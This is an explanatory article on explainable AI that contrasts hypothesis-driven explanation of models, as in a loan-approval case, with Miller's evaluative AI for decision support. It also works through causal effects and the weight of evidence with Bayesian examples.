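# Hypothesis-driven explanation of AI models

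## What is a hypothesis-driven explanation?

A hypothesis-driven explanation is a way of finding out how an AI model behaves by testing claims about it. A person states a claim, such as "asking for a smaller loan would raise the chance of approval", and checks it against the model's outputs. A model here is a trained system that turns inputs into an output such as a class, a score or a text. Each input, such as an applicant's age or the amount requested, is called a feature. The idea belongs to explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make such systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Most XAI methods give a fixed explanation, in which the system chooses the content and the user only receives it. The name "hypothesis-driven explanation", in this sense, comes from *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)* (Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava, 2025),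 which aimed to make explanation methods serve people other than developers.

In one of their cases, Jack applies for a loan at a bank that uses a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The model classifies him as a bad risk. He wants to know why, and what he could change to get the loan.

A feature attribution would give Jack a score for how much each feature contributed to his result. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, splits the difference between the model's average output and Jack's output into one share per feature. To find the loan amount's share, SHAP works out how much the output changes when it adds the amount to a set of other features, and averages that change over all possible sets. In an invented example where the average score is 0.70 and Jack's is 0.40, SHAP might assign −0.15 to the length of the loan, −0.10 to his checking account,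 −0.08 to the amount and +0.03 to his age, which add up to the difference of −0.30.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The software finds it by searching for the application most similar to Jack's that the model would approve. Jack might learn that the model would have accepted a 24-month loan instead of a 36-month one.

Both answers can be correct without answering the question Jack has in mind. Suppose he has found a cheaper car and wants to know whether the model would have approved half the amount. He can't work this out from the −0.08, which measures the contribution of the amount he actually requested, or from the 24 months, because the search stopped at the length of the loan. Someone has to enter half the amount, leave the rest of the application unchanged and run the model again. If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and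 approval starts at 0.50, Jack's hypothesis was false, and he also knows that the amount was not the only obstacle to getting the loan.

### The definition and the loop

Lakkaraju and colleagues define a hypothesis-driven explanation as a structured process in which the user can "test specific assumptions or causal questions" about how the model behaves, instead of just receiving the explanations the system provides. They relate it to evaluative AI, Tim Miller's 2023 proposal that decision aids give evidence for and against people's own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, though they grant that their version is "not exactly what Miller envisioned". Their version uses a causal model to compute a number for each hypothesis, which narrows the range of hypotheses considerably, to those about cause and effect. For example, anyone can check the claim "Most rejected applicants wanted large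 loans" by counting, but it doesn't establish what the model would do if an applicant wanted less.

Together with the workflow they describe, the definition comes to a loop:

1. State the claim. "Halving the requested amount improves the chance of approval." The model's outputs must be able to contradict it.
2. Name the cause and the outcome. Here the cause is the credit amount and the outcome is the model's risk score.
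3. Choose the comparison. The same applicants with half the amount and with the full amount is one choice. People who asked for small loans against people who asked for large ones is another, and it can give a very different answer.
4. Compute the effect, meaning the difference in outcome between the two sides of the comparison.
5. Judge the claim.
6. Revise it, or replace it, and start again. If the amount hardly matters, perhaps the length of the loan does.

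The fifth step is harder than it looks. On the German Credit dataset, a widely used set of 1,000 loan applicants, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that halving the loan amount raises the score by 0.06 on average, and they concluded that a smaller loan helps only marginally. Any increase would have supported the word "improves". If the claim had been that halving the amount gets rejected applicants approved, a rise of 0.06 might well have counted against it. The figure is also an average over applicants, so Jack cannot infer from it what would happen to his own application, which may be more sensitive to the amount than most or not sensitive at all.

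One remedy is to decide what would count for or against a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HYVE, an automated agent that forms hypotheses about what a single component inside a model does. Before running any test, HYVE writes a plan with the prediction, the procedure and the result that would support or refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is refuted, HYVE keeps it on record and proposes a new one that takes the failure into account. A loan applicant could follow the same steps with pencil and paper.

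*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives an example of revision using an interface called the Feature Space Navigator. An applicant from the Statlog credit data, whom the model has rejected, changes the application and sees the score rise slightly, but the decision stays the same. After another change, the model classifies the applicant as a good risk. The scenario illustrates what the interface can do and is not a record of real applicants, who may give up after the first attempt or try changes they could never make in real life.

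### The causal terms

Steps three and four use a few ideas from the study of cause and effect. A causal diagram shows variables connected by arrows, and each arrow represents an assumption that one variable influences another. In the diagram that Lakkaraju and colleagues use for loans, an arrow runs from the credit amount to the predicted risk. Other arrows run from age, and from personal status and sex, to both the amount and the predicted risk. The researchers assumed these arrows rather than discovering them in the data, because an applicant's circumstances plausibly affect how much the applicant asks for.

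A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which distorts a simple comparison. For example, a hypothetical loan model ignores the loan amount but approves 80 of every 100 younger applicants and 40 of every 100 older ones. If 75 of 100 younger applicants ask for small loans and 75 of 100 older applicants ask for large ones, the model will approve 70% of the small loans and 50% of the large ones. This 20-point gap looks like an effect of the loan amount, but it comes entirely from age.

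An intervention removes the illusion. It sets a variable to a value from outside, written do(T = t), instead of observing that the variable has that value. If we halve the amount on every application and run the invented model again, no decision changes. Someone who has only the records of past decisions cannot do this and has to correct for age statistically. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between setting the cause to one value and setting it to another, and in the invented case it is zero.

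Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that most applicants could not draw a causal diagram, so they propose a general-purpose one that the system uses by default. This is a sensible convenience, but part of the explanation stays fixed because the designers have already chosen the assumptions used to test the user's claim.

### Who is asking

Different people have different questions about the same credit model. Jack's questions concern a single application. In another of the paper's scenarios, a regulator called Maya investigates a report that the bank's model is biased with respect to personal status and gender. This claim is about groups, so she cannot test it by rerunning the model on one application. She needs to compare many applicants and find out how much of any gap comes from confounding. As reference points, the workflow provides a model that predicts at random and a deliberately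 biased one that decides only by the protected attribute (a characteristic, such as gender, that decisions are not supposed to depend on). If the bank's model scores close to the biased one, she has grounds for concern.

James, a data scientist, must choose which of several candidate models to deploy. Jack compares versions of a form, whereas James compares models and cares about accuracy as well as bias. James also asks how each feature influences the predicted risk on average. This is a reasonable question, but it is not a hypothesis because no result could prove it wrong. A SHAP summary over the whole dataset answers it well enough. It becomes a hypothesis when James makes a specific claim, such as that the checking account matters more than age. The wider H-XAI framework keeps SHAP and counterfactuals so that users can move from a general question to a test and back to a single case.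 Users often form their hypotheses from fixed explanations like these.

### Explanation as an activity

The idea that people understand a system by probing it is older than the term "hypothesis-driven explanation". In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reviewed decades of work on expert systems and tutoring software. They found that some of the first generation of these programs were built on the assumption that only the human had to learn or change. They instead describe explaining as a process in which the human and the program adjust to each other.

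*Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) draws on Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the term "abduction" for forming explanatory hypotheses. Hoffman and colleagues assembled a sequence from Peirce's scattered remarks: a person notices something surprising, thinks of one or more possible explanations, weighs their plausibility, and settles on one until further inquiry counts against it. They concluded that being an explanation "characterizes an activity" and is not a property of a statement or display, and that software that gives users ready-made explanations will be of limited value. Their argument rests on philosophy and psychology, without an experiment of their own. Peirce's sequence starts earlier than the loop of Lakkaraju and colleagues, with a surprise and usually with rival ideas. The rivals matter because testing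 one claim by itself does not show whether another would have done better.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM about what users want to ask of AI systems. (This is Sarah Miller, not Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI.) To prompt the interviews, they built the XAI Question Bank, a list of typical user questions in nine categories. Four categories cover the model's input data, its output, its performance and how it works overall. The other five concern single cases: why the model gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, what change would produce a different result, and how far the input could change without changing the result. Liao and colleagues then matched explanation methods to the questions. For example, attributions for a single prediction answer "why",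 and methods that show how the output changes with a feature answer "what if".

One interviewee had run into that gap with LIME, an attribution method similar in purpose to SHAP. LIME would attribute a prediction that a garment would not sell to its boot cut, but the interviewee asked, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" That question is effectively a hypothesis, and the static explanation offered no way to test it.

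The same interviews suggest that users may rarely bring hypotheses to a model. The researchers counted 170 user questions in the transcripts, and only three were what-if questions or questions about how to get a different result. Liao and colleagues point out that few commercial products offered such features at the time, and that people may start asking once they know they can. They also interviewed designers at a single company, not end users. The low count is therefore only weak evidence of low demand, though it doesn't suggest high demand either.

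In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) went on to propose that design teams start from users' questions and then choose the technique. Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted this taxonomy for their own scenarios. They found that it did not explicitly cover questions about fairness or sensitivity to perturbed inputs, and put most of theirs under performance.

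Software for asking such questions already existed. Google researchers had built the What-If Tool, which *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes as a visual interface to any trained model. A user picks a data point, edits a value, runs the model again and sees the new output beside the old. The first user need the team identified from its studies was to "test multiple hypotheses with minimal code". The tool treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. In one demonstration, two models disagree about whether a person in census data earns at least $50,000 a year, and the user explores how capital gains affect each model's prediction. The team had also hoped to reach journalists and activists, but the audience was mostly technical because users had to bring a trained model and a dataset.

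*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets users type questions about a model in ordinary English. A language model translates each question into a small formal language with operations such as "filter", "change" and "predict". The system runs these operations on the model under study and uses a template to turn the result into a reply. Its grammar covers 30 of the 31 core questions that the team took from the XAI Question Bank.

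They compared it with a conventional point-and-click dashboard, using a diabetes model, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning:

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those completed | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of those completed | 62.5% | 100% |
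| Median time per question, all participants | 158.8 s | 76.3 s |

These large differences show that plain language makes it much easier to get an answer out of a model. But the researchers wrote the questions, and each had a known answer (for example, whether glucose matters more than age for patient 49), so participants did not have to think of a claim worth testing or decide what a result meant for it.

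Later tools let users test hypotheses about a model's internal components as well as its inputs. In SemanticLens, the main example in *X-SYS* (2026), users suppress or amplify these components and observe how the prediction changes.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

In one TalkToModel conversation, a user asks what would happen if everyone over 30 had a body mass index ten points higher. The share of people the model predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. This is a fact about the model, not necessarily about patients. The "change" operation raises body mass index but leaves glucose and every other feature the same, which is not how people gain weight, and the model could also be wrong about heavier patients.

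A loan applicant's claim that "the model would approve me at half the amount" is a hypothesis about the model, and rerunning the model tests it. Testing "I would be likelier to repay half the amount" requires records of who repaid, because it is a hypothesis about the world. When Lakkaraju and colleagues doubled applicants' ages, the predicted creditworthiness fell. This supports the claim that the model treats older applicants as riskier, but it doesn't show whether they are. Someone who confused the two claims would mistake a sign of possible bias for a justification of it.

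In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) make a related argument about XAI in science. XAI in a narrow sense explains how a model works, but in a broad sense it also includes methods that reveal which patterns in the data a model has learned, and these patterns may point to mechanisms in nature. Boge and Mosig argue that the outputs of such methods can help scientists understand the world, provided that researchers make the resulting explanations testable. Otherwise the explanations risk becoming "just so stories", a phrase from an old debate in evolutionary biology about explanations so flexible that no finding could count against them. A testable hypothesis must be precise, and scientists must be able to define the conditions under which they would reject it.

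For the test itself they borrow a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. With H for the hypothesis and E for a new piece of evidence, and with everything already known in the background, it is

(P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)) / (P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)).

The support that evidence E gives a hypothesis H can be measured as the probability of H when E occurs minus its probability when E does not. The value runs from −1 to 1. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.8. Evidence is most useful when one hypothesis explains the result well and its rival explains the absence of that result. For example, lemons cured scurvy, which fitted the idea that any citrus juice would work. Boiled juice and West Indian limes then failed, which that idea could not explain. The failures made sense if the cure was a particular compound, plentiful only in fresh lemons.

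The two kinds of claim are harder to separate in the laboratory. Boge and Mosig discuss models that label tissue images as cancerous, with a heatmap showing which regions mattered most. The hypothesis that the highlighted regions contain tumour is used to explain the model's decision. Checking this claim about the model's reasons requires new data from the world, because the image lacks the molecular evidence. A researcher has to cut those regions out of the tissue and look for mutations.

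Boge and Mosig's best case of a hypothesis about nature comes from drug research. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on one biological target from compounds that act on two. Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, showed that the models often relied on a caffeine structure inside the molecule. This suggested the hypothesis that, in this class of compounds, the caffeine structure causes the double action. A literature search turned up a 2008 study in which other caffeine derivatives did act on two targets. Boge and Mosig argue that this left a real link to caffeine as the only reasonable explanation. That seems too strong, because the study does not show that comparable molecules without caffeine behave differently. They also describe a stronger test, which would compare a large and varied group of chemicals that contain the structure with a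 control group that lacks it to see where the double action appears.

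## What does Miller's evaluative AI propose, and how does it differ?

Tim Miller designed evaluative AI for people who have to make a decision and answer for it, such as a doctor judging whether a dark patch on a patient's back is melanoma. How a diagnostic model arrives at its output matters to the doctor only as far as it helps with that judgment. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) is a position paper that argues mostly from earlier studies and does not test the proposal. It criticizes recommendation-driven support, meaning software that gives an answer, usually with reasons for it.

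Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends, both with a record of good judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right, confident or not, and then argues for it. Prudence rarely gives an opinion, but asks what the other person has in mind, sets out the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative that comes up, until the other person reaches a decision. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster.

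The poll is weak evidence because the name "Bluster" suggests which friend is supposed to be worse. The two friends also differ in three ways at once: Prudence withholds an opinion, offers evidence on both sides, and lets the other person choose what to discuss. A third friend could give an opinion, admit how uncertain it is, and then go through the alternatives just as patiently. Miller has to show why that friend would be worse than Prudence.

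### Why recommendations disappoint

The designers of early decision aids assumed that people would consider a recommendation and follow it when appropriate. In practice, many users rejected recommendations that were right (under-reliance), and others followed recommendations that were wrong (over-reliance). A user who sees only an answer can judge it only by the tool's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case, and their own expertise. Miller is not surprised that experts then rely on their own judgement and novices rely on the tool.

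Researchers in explainable AI hoped that giving reasons for an AI's recommendations would help people tell good ones from bad. Miller reviews several experiments in which most participants paid little attention to the reasons. Some who did read them became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Miller's group saw something similar when expert board-game players used an AI assistant. Many did not really engage with its recommendations or explanations, and the changes in play were too small for a statistically significant improvement. Miller also cites a few studies in which explanations helped.

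Miller thinks one cause of the failure is loss of control. Suppose the doctor suspects melanoma and the software answers "basal cell carcinoma", citing the location of the patch and the bleeding. The doctor can accept or reject this answer but cannot find out what evidence supports melanoma. A contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?", only adds reasons why the software rejected the alternative. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this pattern "recommend and defend".

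The other cause is that recommendations do not fit how people make decisions. Miller draws on philosophy and psychology for this argument.

### How people reach a decision

Miller takes the outline of evaluative AI from Peirce's account of abduction, in which a person notices something surprising, considers rival hypotheses, and reaches a provisional answer. A doctor who is given an AI recommendation starts near the end of this process, with a hypothesis they didn't form themselves.

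Peirce also gave abduction a logical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* reproduces. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this inference cannot produce a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand. This matters for decision support because a tool that only evaluates the user's own hypotheses doesn't help a doctor who hasn't thought of the right disease.

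Miller's account of where hypotheses come from relies on the psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experts make decisions. In Klein's data/frame theory, a frame is an explanatory structure, such as a doctor's idea of how a certain disease develops. The data are the observations the frame has to account for, along with the inferences people draw from them. Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* describes making sense of a situation as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. People use the frame to guide their search for more data, and the data can force them to change the frame. According to Miller, Klein's studies show that experts first use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few likely frames. They then go through these one by one, and good experts look for evidence both for and against each frame.

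Miller views intuition more favorably than many researchers in the field do. A popular theory divides thinking into fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate kinds, and some researchers conclude that software should restrain the fast kind. Miller replies that much of an expert's skill lies in intuition, and cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition clearly outperformed deliberate hypothesis testing. In a later talk, *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller listed the need to override intuition among the "false assumptions" behind explainable AI. Two others were that people look to machines for recommendations and that people look to machines for explanations.

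Miller cites J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing people negative evidence, but a weaker one for withholding recommendations, because a doctor could in principle try just as hard to refute a machine's suggestion. To justify Prudence giving no recommendations, Miller also needs the claim that people tend to stop looking once they receive an answer, which rests on the experiments about over-reliance.

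### Cognitive forcing

Other researchers had already tried to stop people from accepting answers too quickly. Cognitive forcing changes the procedure so that users have to think about a decision before they see the machine's answer, or without ever seeing it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe four designs:

- **On demand:** the recommendation appears only if the user asks for it.
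- **Update:** the user decides first, then sees the recommendation and may change the decision.
- **Wait:** the recommendation appears after 30 seconds.
- **Explanation only:** the user sees the machine's reasons but never its recommendation.

In Miller's summary of the experiments, cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly because people became more willing to disregard wrong recommendations, but it did not significantly improve their performance on the task. Participants also liked these designs least, which the experimenters attributed to a general reluctance to spend mental effort. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, describes the explanation-only design more favourably, saying it led to better decisions and more learning.

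Miller regards cognitive forcing as an improvement, but still likens it to Bluster because the machine gives reasons only for the option it has picked, whether the user sees that option late or never. A doctor who suspects a different diagnosis gets no help in assessing it. In the explanation-only design, the user may also have to guess which answer the reasons support.

### Scoring five kinds of decision support

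To compare these approaches, Miller needs a standard for good decision support. It comes from decision research, where Yates and Potworowski had listed ten "cardinal decision issues" that any decision raises, from whether a decision is needed at all to how to carry it out. Miller draws five criteria from their list and adds a sixth, that the tool should be understandable. A good tool helps people to:

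- **Options:** identify the options and narrow them down to the realistic ones.
- **Possibilities:** identify what could happen under each option.
- **Judgement:** judge which outcomes are most likely.
- **Value:** identify the good and bad effects on everyone concerned.
- **Trade-offs:** weigh the options against each other on all of these points.
- **Understandable:** understand how and why the tool works, and when it fails.

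Miller then scores five approaches. One is the interpretable model, which uses few features and combines them simply enough for a person to follow. A score of "partly" generally means that the approach helps the user only with the recommended option.

| | Options | Possibilities | Judgement | Value | Trade-offs | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | no | partly | partly | no | no | no |
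| Recommendation with explanation | no | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Interpretable model | no | partly | partly | no | no | yes |
| Cognitive forcing | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Evaluative AI | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Evaluative AI scores much higher than the other approaches, but Miller both proposed it and chose the criteria. The scores are based on the support each approach is designed to offer, and a tool could offer all of that support without improving anyone's decisions.

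All five approaches have a "no" under "Value", and this gap deserves more attention than it gets. Whether to remove a suspicious lesion depends on how likely it is to be cancer, but also on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to cut out something harmless. None of the approaches helps the doctor or the patient compare those two mistakes.

### The skin-lesion example

Miller illustrates the idea with a sketch of an interface for diagnosing skin lesions. The task comes from a 2018 research challenge in which software had to assign each lesion to one of seven categories, using a magnified image and details such as its location on the body.

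All seven diagnoses appear on the screen, and the software highlights the three it rates as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). The doctor selects one to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, the evidence in favour is the lesion's location on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding. The evidence against is its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour. The doctor can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against it. In this sketch, the software gives no verdict, and the doctor decides by combining the evidence with information the software doesn't have, such as the patient's history.

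*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) implemented this idea in software, with a web demonstration that shows users positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses.

The sketch also partly addresses Frankfurt's objection, because a doctor who hadn't thought of actinic keratosis will see it highlighted. But the doctor loses some control, because the software now influences which hypotheses they consider. If it wrongly rates the true diagnosis as unlikely, that diagnosis isn't highlighted and appears among the other four, where the doctor may never select it.

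Users can also work out the recommendation when it isn't shown. Le and colleagues measured evidence by its weight, the logarithm of how many times more likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In their version, when all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the one with the largest total weight is the model's prediction, so a user can find the recommendation by adding up the evidence on the screen. The approach still has some value, because this takes some effort and the user sees the evidence against the winning hypothesis along the way. But the difference between Bluster and Prudence is smaller than the story suggests.

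More recent work comes closer to showing the user an answer. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as ranking all the hypotheses by the evidence for and against them. It proposes a network in which pieces of evidence and hypotheses support or attack one another. A user who disagrees with a weight or thinks something is missing can change the network, and so the ranking. In the paper's simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie with a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31.

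Yin and colleagues stress that such a ranking is not a final decision. But a ranked list usually puts one option first, and Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one, just as recommendations do. The tie in the example hides this problem. It is hard to say how much the problem matters in practice, since Yin and colleagues found only a handful of attempts to build evaluative AI.

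### Would people look at the evidence?

Miller himself raises the most obvious objection, that people who ignore recommendations and the explanations attached to them may ignore evidence too. He concedes that evaluative AI, like earlier work, assumes people care at all about what a machine has to offer, and he calls disengagement "a very real risk". He replies that users will have more control, and that the tool will support a process they follow naturally instead of disrupting it.

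Past results with explanations give some reason for pessimism. Evidence takes as much effort to read as an explanation and often contains the same information. Kornowicz, for instance, sorted SHAP values into evidence for and against, with features that raised the model's output on one side and features that lowered it on the other. People who skip a chart of SHAP values labelled "explanation" will probably also skip it if it is relabelled "evidence".

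But the record cannot settle the matter, because removing the recommendation changes the user's incentives. A user who is given an answer can finish the task without reading the reasons for it. Without the answer, the evidence is the only help the tool provides, so the user has more reason to read it. It is still easy to ignore the tool and decide alone, though. That is fine for a confident expert who is right, but otherwise it replaces over-reliance with under-reliance.

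Early results are also mixed, showing that people can engage with evidence but don't always do so. When Kornowicz put the evidence behind two buttons, 57 of 91 participants opened it in every round. Le and colleagues showed participants evidence for every option, and they used it more often than participants who saw evidence only for the machine's choice.

In defending intuition, Miller points out that the older studies showing a lack of engagement mostly involved members of the public making low-stakes decisions, so their results may not apply to experts. But if so, experts may also pay more attention to explanations than those studies suggest, which would weaken a good part of the case against explainable AI. The board-game players were experts, but little depended on whether they won.

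Even if people do engage, Miller expects evaluative AI to demand more work than a recommendation and users to like it less. Showing only the most likely hypotheses and prioritising the most important evidence would help, but a single answer will always be quicker to read. Miller therefore recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore. A dermatologist examining one puzzling lesion fits this description, but may not if the waiting room is full. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when time is short, little is at stake, or an organisation has to make decisions at scale. The paper's title exaggerates his claim, which is only that justified recommendations are dead in some situations.

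### Hypotheses about the patient and hypotheses about the model

Miller calls his approach "hypothesis-driven decision support", which later papers often shorten to "hypothesis-driven". This makes it easy to confuse with the hypothesis-driven explanation of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Miller's user asks a question about the world, such as "is this melanoma?", while the user of a hypothesis-driven explanation asks one about the model, such as "does age lower this model's score?"

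Miller draws this distinction himself, arguing that anyone who makes a decision with the help of software reasons about both the case and the software. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) phrases the two as questions for a forensic analyst, "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?" Miller's table compares the two processes for medical diagnosis. The version below adds the loan example in the last column.

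| Step in the reasoning | Explainable AI (Miller) | Evaluative AI (Miller) | Hypothesis-driven explanation (loan example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to explain | The AI's diagnosis | The patient's symptoms | The model's low score for older applicants |
| Hypotheses | How the AI reasoned | Medical conditions | Age itself lowers the score |
| Evidence | Models and explanatory information | Evidence for and against each condition | Change in the score when age changes |
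| Judgement | What caused the AI's diagnosis | How likely each condition is | Whether age lowers the score, and by how much |

The loan column matches the explainable AI column because both are about the software. Lakkaraju and colleagues took a way of working that Miller recommends for diagnosing patients and applied it to the model instead, which is why they call their version "not exactly what Miller envisioned".

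Miller wanted the doctor to spend less time on the model because a recommendation makes the doctor work out why the software produced it, and then use that to form a view about the patient. Without a recommendation, the doctor can start from the symptoms. Benk and Miller add that these two tasks are not separate, since a suggested match can change how much evidence the analyst demands before calling it a match. In their experiment with word puzzles, recommendations lowered this threshold.

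The different subjects also call for different kinds of evidence. Hypothesis-driven explanations use causal effects, because a user can run a model on any input, as often as needed, and see how changing one feature affects the output. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that doubling applicants' ages lowers the score by 0.35 on average, and that halving the length of the loan raises it by 0.097. A doctor can't change whether a patient has melanoma to see how the symptoms respond, and has to reason backwards from the symptoms to the condition that best accounts for them. Evaluative AI therefore uses evidence for and against a hypothesis.

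Miller's user also has rival hypotheses to compare. A doctor who finds evidence against basal cell carcinoma can go back to melanoma or actinic keratosis, one of which may explain the symptoms better. The loan example has one claim and one number, so a failed test would not have pointed to a better claim.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also see a difference in audience, because they think evaluative AI still mainly serves the organisations that use these systems and neglects the people the systems affect. In their example, Jack has been refused a loan. A list of evidence for and against "Jack will repay" might help a loan officer decide whether he is a good risk, but Jack doesn't have to make that decision. He wants to know what would change the model's output.

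In both approaches, the user chooses a hypothesis to test, the result can count against it, and the user can then revise it and try again. A fixed explanation offers none of this. The designers also keep some control in both, through the highlighted diagnoses in one and the default causal diagram in the other.

### When a decision maker needs both

When the software gives evidence instead of a recommendation, the doctor still has to decide whether to trust that evidence. Miller marks evaluative AI as understandable in his table, but a list of points for and against melanoma does not show how the software arrived at that list.

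In an example from Le and colleagues, a clinician looks at an image of a lesion and notices that dense hair carries a lot of weight in the model's evidence. The clinician should ignore it, because medical knowledge is enough to show that hair has no bearing on the diagnosis. The lesion's location is harder to judge. It could be a real clue, or the model could rely on it only because of an accident in its training images. The clinician could keep the image, change the recorded location, and see how far the evidence shifts. This small hypothesis-driven explanation inside an evaluative tool would show how heavily the model relies on location, and the clinician would then have to judge whether medicine justifies that reliance.

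Evidence can mislead people who never ask such questions. In the experiments of Le and colleagues, participants estimated whether houses had a low, medium or high price. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium", and there was strong evidence against "high". The correct answer was "high", but every participant who saw the evidence for all three options chose "medium". They were given no recommendation and relied too much on the evidence.

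A doctor does not have to investigate the model during every consultation. A data scientist can test once, before the clinic starts using the tool, whether the model generally gives too much weight to location. The doctor then has to investigate only the unusual cases, such as an image full of hair or a patient unlike those in the training data. The doctor most needs both kinds of question when a single piece of evidence decides the diagnosis and medical knowledge alone can't show whether that evidence is sound.

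Other users often need only one kind of evidence. Jack only needs to know how the model would treat a different application. Maya, the regulator investigating the bank, can also start with the model and test whether personal status or gender changes its scores. If either does, the bank may reply that the groups repay at different rates, and Maya will then need evidence about borrowers too.

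## How is evidence for and against a hypothesis calculated?

Miller's sketch of a skin-lesion tool lists features for and against each diagnosis, but it doesn't explain how the software would decide which list a feature belongs on. Several later tools do this with the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)],

where P(x | h) is the probability of x if h is true, and P(x | not h) is its probability if h is false. Suppose that 60% of melanomas are asymmetric, but only 20% of other lesions. Asymmetry is then three times as likely if the lesion is a melanoma, and its weight is the natural logarithm of 3, or +1.10. A positive weight counts in favour of the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. A weight of zero means that the observation is equally likely either way.

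Alan Turing used this measure as a codebreaker in 1941, as the statistician Good recalls in *Weight of Evidence* (1985). Turing's unit was the deciban. One deciban of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change that human judgement can perceive. The asymmetry above comes to a little under five decibans. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) turned the measure into a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models.

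### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x).

The same rule holds for "not h". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(x):

P(h | x) / P(not h | x) = [P(h) / P(not h)] × [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

The probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation is its odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition:

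posterior log odds = prior log odds + woe(h | x).

The weight of evidence is the change in log odds from before the observation (the prior log odds) to after it (the posterior log odds).

Good derives the logarithm from a few requirements. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation. Together with the prior, it should determine the posterior, and the weights of successive pieces of evidence should add up. Apart from the choice of base, only the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities meets all these requirements. The difference between the posterior and prior probabilities is a simpler measure, but it can give the same value to very different changes in the odds. A rise from 0.50 to 0.75 triples the odds, while an equal rise from 0.75 to 1 makes the hypothesis certain.

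In an invented example, a doctor considers melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis equally likely diagnoses for a skin lesion. Melanoma therefore starts with a probability of 1/3, odds of 1 to 2 and log odds of −0.69. The lesion is asymmetric and bleeds.

| | Probability if melanoma | Probability otherwise | Weight | Log odds of melanoma | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
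| Start | | | | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| Asymmetry | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.10 | +0.41 | 0.60 |
| Bleeding | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.29 | +0.12 | 0.53 |

The two weights add up to +0.81, which raises the probability of melanoma from one in three to slightly over one half. In a clinic where only one lesion in 100 is a melanoma, the same total would raise it from 1% to about 2%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues see this separation of evidence from base rates as an advantage, because people tend to neglect base rates. But users who see only the weights have to supply the base rate themselves, and those who forget it may find +0.81 alarming.

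### When the weights add up exactly

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and every other number multiplies them by 4/5. Whichever die it is, one throw doesn't influence the next, so the weights of a hundred throws simply add up. In general, simple addition is exact if the observations are independent when the hypothesis is true and also independent when it is false. Otherwise, the weight of each new observation has to take the earlier ones into account:

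woe(h | x₁ and x₂) = woe(h | x₁) + woe(h | x₂, given x₁).

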